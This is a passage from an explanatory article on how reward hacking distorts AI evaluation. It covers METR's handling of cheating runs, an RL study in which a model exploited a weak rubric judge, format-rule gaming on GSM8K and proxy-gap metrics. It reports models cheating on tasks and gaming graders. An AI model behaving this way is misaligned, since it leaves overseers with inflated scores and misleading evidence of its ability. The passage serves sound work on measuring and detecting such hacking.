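That assumption fails if the model hacks mainly when it is stuck. Consider two hypothetical models that can each solve 20 of 100 long tasks. The first makes an honest attempt at every task, then cheats on 60 of the 80 it can't solve. Dropping those 60 runs leaves 20 successes and 20 failures, a score of 50%, while counting them as failures gives the correct 20%. The second cheats on 60 tasks at random without trying to solve them, and solves 8 of the other 40. Dropping its cheating runs gives the correct 20%, while counting them as failures gives 8%. The better scoring rule therefore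 depends on when and why the model cheats.

Dropping runs can also change the mix of tasks. In Sol's case, it left no data for several of the long tasks that METR considers informative. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't to locate the model's limit. Without results from the hardest tasks, the curve is poorly constrained at long durations. This helps explain why the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

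Rerunning the affected tasks with the exploits removed would replace the assumption about q with data, but the new score would still be only a lower bound on the model's ability.

### Two models that trade places

The scoring rule can also determine which of two models appears more capable. In an invented example, model A solves 50% of the problems, hacks 5% and fails the other 45% without hacking. Model B solves 40%, hacks 30% and fails the other 30% without hacking.

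| Treatment of hacks | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 55% | 70% | B |
| Failures | 50% | 40% | A |
| Dropped | 52.6% | 57.1% | B |

Model B leads under two of the three rules, but that doesn't make it more likely to be the better model. If both models would solve the same share q of the problems they hacked, their scores with the loophole closed would be 50 + 5q for Model A and 40 + 30q for Model B. The scores are equal at 52% when q is 0.4, and Model B is more capable only if q is higher.

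A model leads another under all three rules if it solves more problems and has fewer honest failures. Solving more problems puts it ahead when hacks count as failures. Having fewer honest failures puts it ahead when hacks count as successes, because honest failures are then the only failures. It also leads when hacks are dropped, because the score then depends only on solved problems and honest failures. Model A solves more problems than model B but also has more honest failures, so it falls behind when hacks count as successes.

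Model C solves 35% of the problems, hacks 10% and fails the other 55% without hacking. It scores 45% if hacks count as successes, 35% if they count as failures and 38.9% if they are excluded. Model A scores higher than model C in all three cases, although both models' scores change. The ranking stays the same here because model A solves 50% without counting any hacks, while model C would reach only 45% even if it could solve every problem it hacked.

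Even when the three rules agree on which model scores higher, they may not settle which is more capable. A model that solves 45% of problems and hacks 7% also scores below model A under all three rules. But if it could solve every problem it hacked, and model A could solve none of the problems it hacked, it would be able to solve 52% and model A 50%.

### The same answers before different judges

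When a model has outgrown a test suite, the suite needs harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Open-ended work of this kind has no automatic check, so the result also depends on who judges it.

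Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model acted as the judge and decided whether an answer met each criterion. The reward was

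R = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and gᵢ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise.

For both medicine and science, Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B. They also used a panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

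The panel then marked the trained models' answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judges. When the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, was the training judge, its scores rose sharply while the panel's rose much less and levelled off, so scoring invariance failed badly. When the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was the training judge, its scores stayed close to the panel's, and scoring invariance held approximately.

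Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The share can rise without the judge making more mistakes. For example, if mistaken acceptances stay at 40 while genuine ones fall from 60 to 20, the share rises from 40% to 67%. The gap between the two reward curves is clearer evidence that the model was exploiting the weaker judge.

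Common mistakes included accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion and crediting a claim that was not in the answer. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about one seventh as often.

The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. Both models were scored the same way after training on different rewards, so the result counts against training invariance, at least for performance. But there was only one run for each reward, and the difference could change with another seed.

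A stronger judge cannot correct a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of three judges compare medical answers from the untrained model and the model trained with the stronger judge, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

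About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and training made the answers much longer. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

It is unclear which verdict is closer to the intended objective. Judges without a rubric may undervalue a thorough answer because it is long, and all the judges are language models that may share the same errors. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts only on individual criteria, so the check supports the panel's use of the rubric more than its overall preferences. Still, the fall in factual correctness is hard to reconcile with better medical advice.

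Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. A smaller difference means that the model's ordinary answers are more like those it writes with the rubric. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until about the end of training, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Since the measure relies on the rubric, it probably can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out.

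### Finding the answer in the text

Even when a problem has one correct answer, the scorer needs a rule for finding the model's answer in its response. In June 2026, a researcher compared three such rules on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Claude Haiku 4.5 first identified the final answer in each of 500 responses from the untrained model, and 140 of those answers (28.0%) were correct. The table shows how the three rules scored the same responses.

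| Rule | A response is correct if | Score | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | The right number appears anywhere | 38.4% | 57 | 5 |
| Last number | The last number is right | 26.6% | 5 | 12 |
| Strict tag | The right number is inside the requested answer tags | 9.2% | 2 | 96 |

The lenient rule accepts nearly every correct response, but it also accepts some wrong ones, because the right number can appear in the working of a response that ends with a wrong answer. The strict rule rarely accepts a wrong response, but it rejects many correct ones because the untrained model often omitted the tags. The last-number rule comes closest to the true rate, partly because some of its errors cancel out.

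The researcher then trained the model on 100 problems with each rule as the reward. With the strict rule, the model mostly learned to use the tags. Its use of them rose from 41.7% to 89.0%, and its score by the strict rule rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but its score by the last-number rule rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%. The strict score alone would therefore overstate its improvement in mathematics. In a separate run that rewarded only the tags, the model used them every time by the end, and its accuracy by the last-number rule fell from 22.8% to 2.5%.

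The conclusion also depended on whether the model sampled its answers at random or used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The table compares the trained models under greedy decoding, where Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the answers, and under sampling, where the last-number rule extracted them.

| Training reward | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.0% | 26.5% |
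| Lenient | 46.0% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| Strict tag | 48.0% | 28.2% |

Training with the last-number rule seems to lower accuracy by 14 points under greedy decoding but raise it by 6 points under sampling. The model trained with the strict rule ranks first in one column and last among the trained models in the other. The columns also differ in how the scorer found the answers, but this probably matters less than decoding, because under greedy decoding the untrained model scored about 44% by the last-number rule and 46.0% by the judge.

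The rankings are not very reliable because each reward had only one training run and the greedy test had only 50 problems. The 14-point drop is seven problems, or about 1.5 standard errors. The scores for the 500 responses are more reliable because they come from applying each rule to the same text and don't depend on a training run.

### Measuring the gap between two scores

If a proxy and the intended objective disagree, the natural next step is to subtract one score from the other. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the result the signed proxy gap:

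g(π) = J_P(π) − J_I(π).

In one of Wahi's examples, a production system got a new prompt with no change to the model's weights. A judge then passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, because the new prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

The signed gap makes sense only when both scores use the same scale. In the invented example below, two separate training runs turn a model with a true score of 0.30 into models X and Y. The last column shows the gap if the proxy awards two points for each success instead of one.

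| Model | True score | Proxy score | Gap | Gap with proxy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| X | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

In the original units, model Y has the larger gap, which fits with its proxy score rising without any improvement on the task. Doubling the proxy scores gives model X the larger gap, although none of the models has changed. Doubling them would not change what a model learns under GRPO either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

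Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has changed from the starting model's, which removes the effect of a constant offset. If the proxy awarded every model an extra 0.10, all three gaps would grow by 0.10 but the changes between them would stay the same. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the same reasoning to two judges that score a model's answers every 20 training steps. It treats a widening difference between their scores as the sign of hacking, since a fixed bias in either judge would not affect how that difference changes.

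However, subtracting the starting gap does not correct for a difference in scale. In the original units, model X's gap has not changed since the start of training. If the proxy scores are doubled, the gap has grown by 0.50, so a run in which both scores improved equally looks like hacking. SpecBench avoids this problem because its visible and hidden scores are both pass rates.

The gap between two pass rates can still mislead if the judge makes random errors. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. A model with a true score of 30% scores 44% with this judge, a gap of 14 points. If the model's true score rises to 80%, the judge gives it 84%, and the gap shrinks to 4 points because there are fewer wrong answers to accept. The judge is no more reliable than before, and the shrinking gap could hide some growth in hacking. So it helps to report both scores as well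 as the gap, as Wahi recommends.

Rescaling a score or adding a constant to it changes the models' scores but not their ranking. Other changes can reverse the ranking, even if they never score a worse answer above a better one. Suppose one model passes all the tests on half of the problems and no tests on the rest, while a second passes 80% of the tests on every problem. The second model leads 80% to 50% on the average share of tests passed, but the first leads 50% to 0% if an answer counts only when it passes every test.
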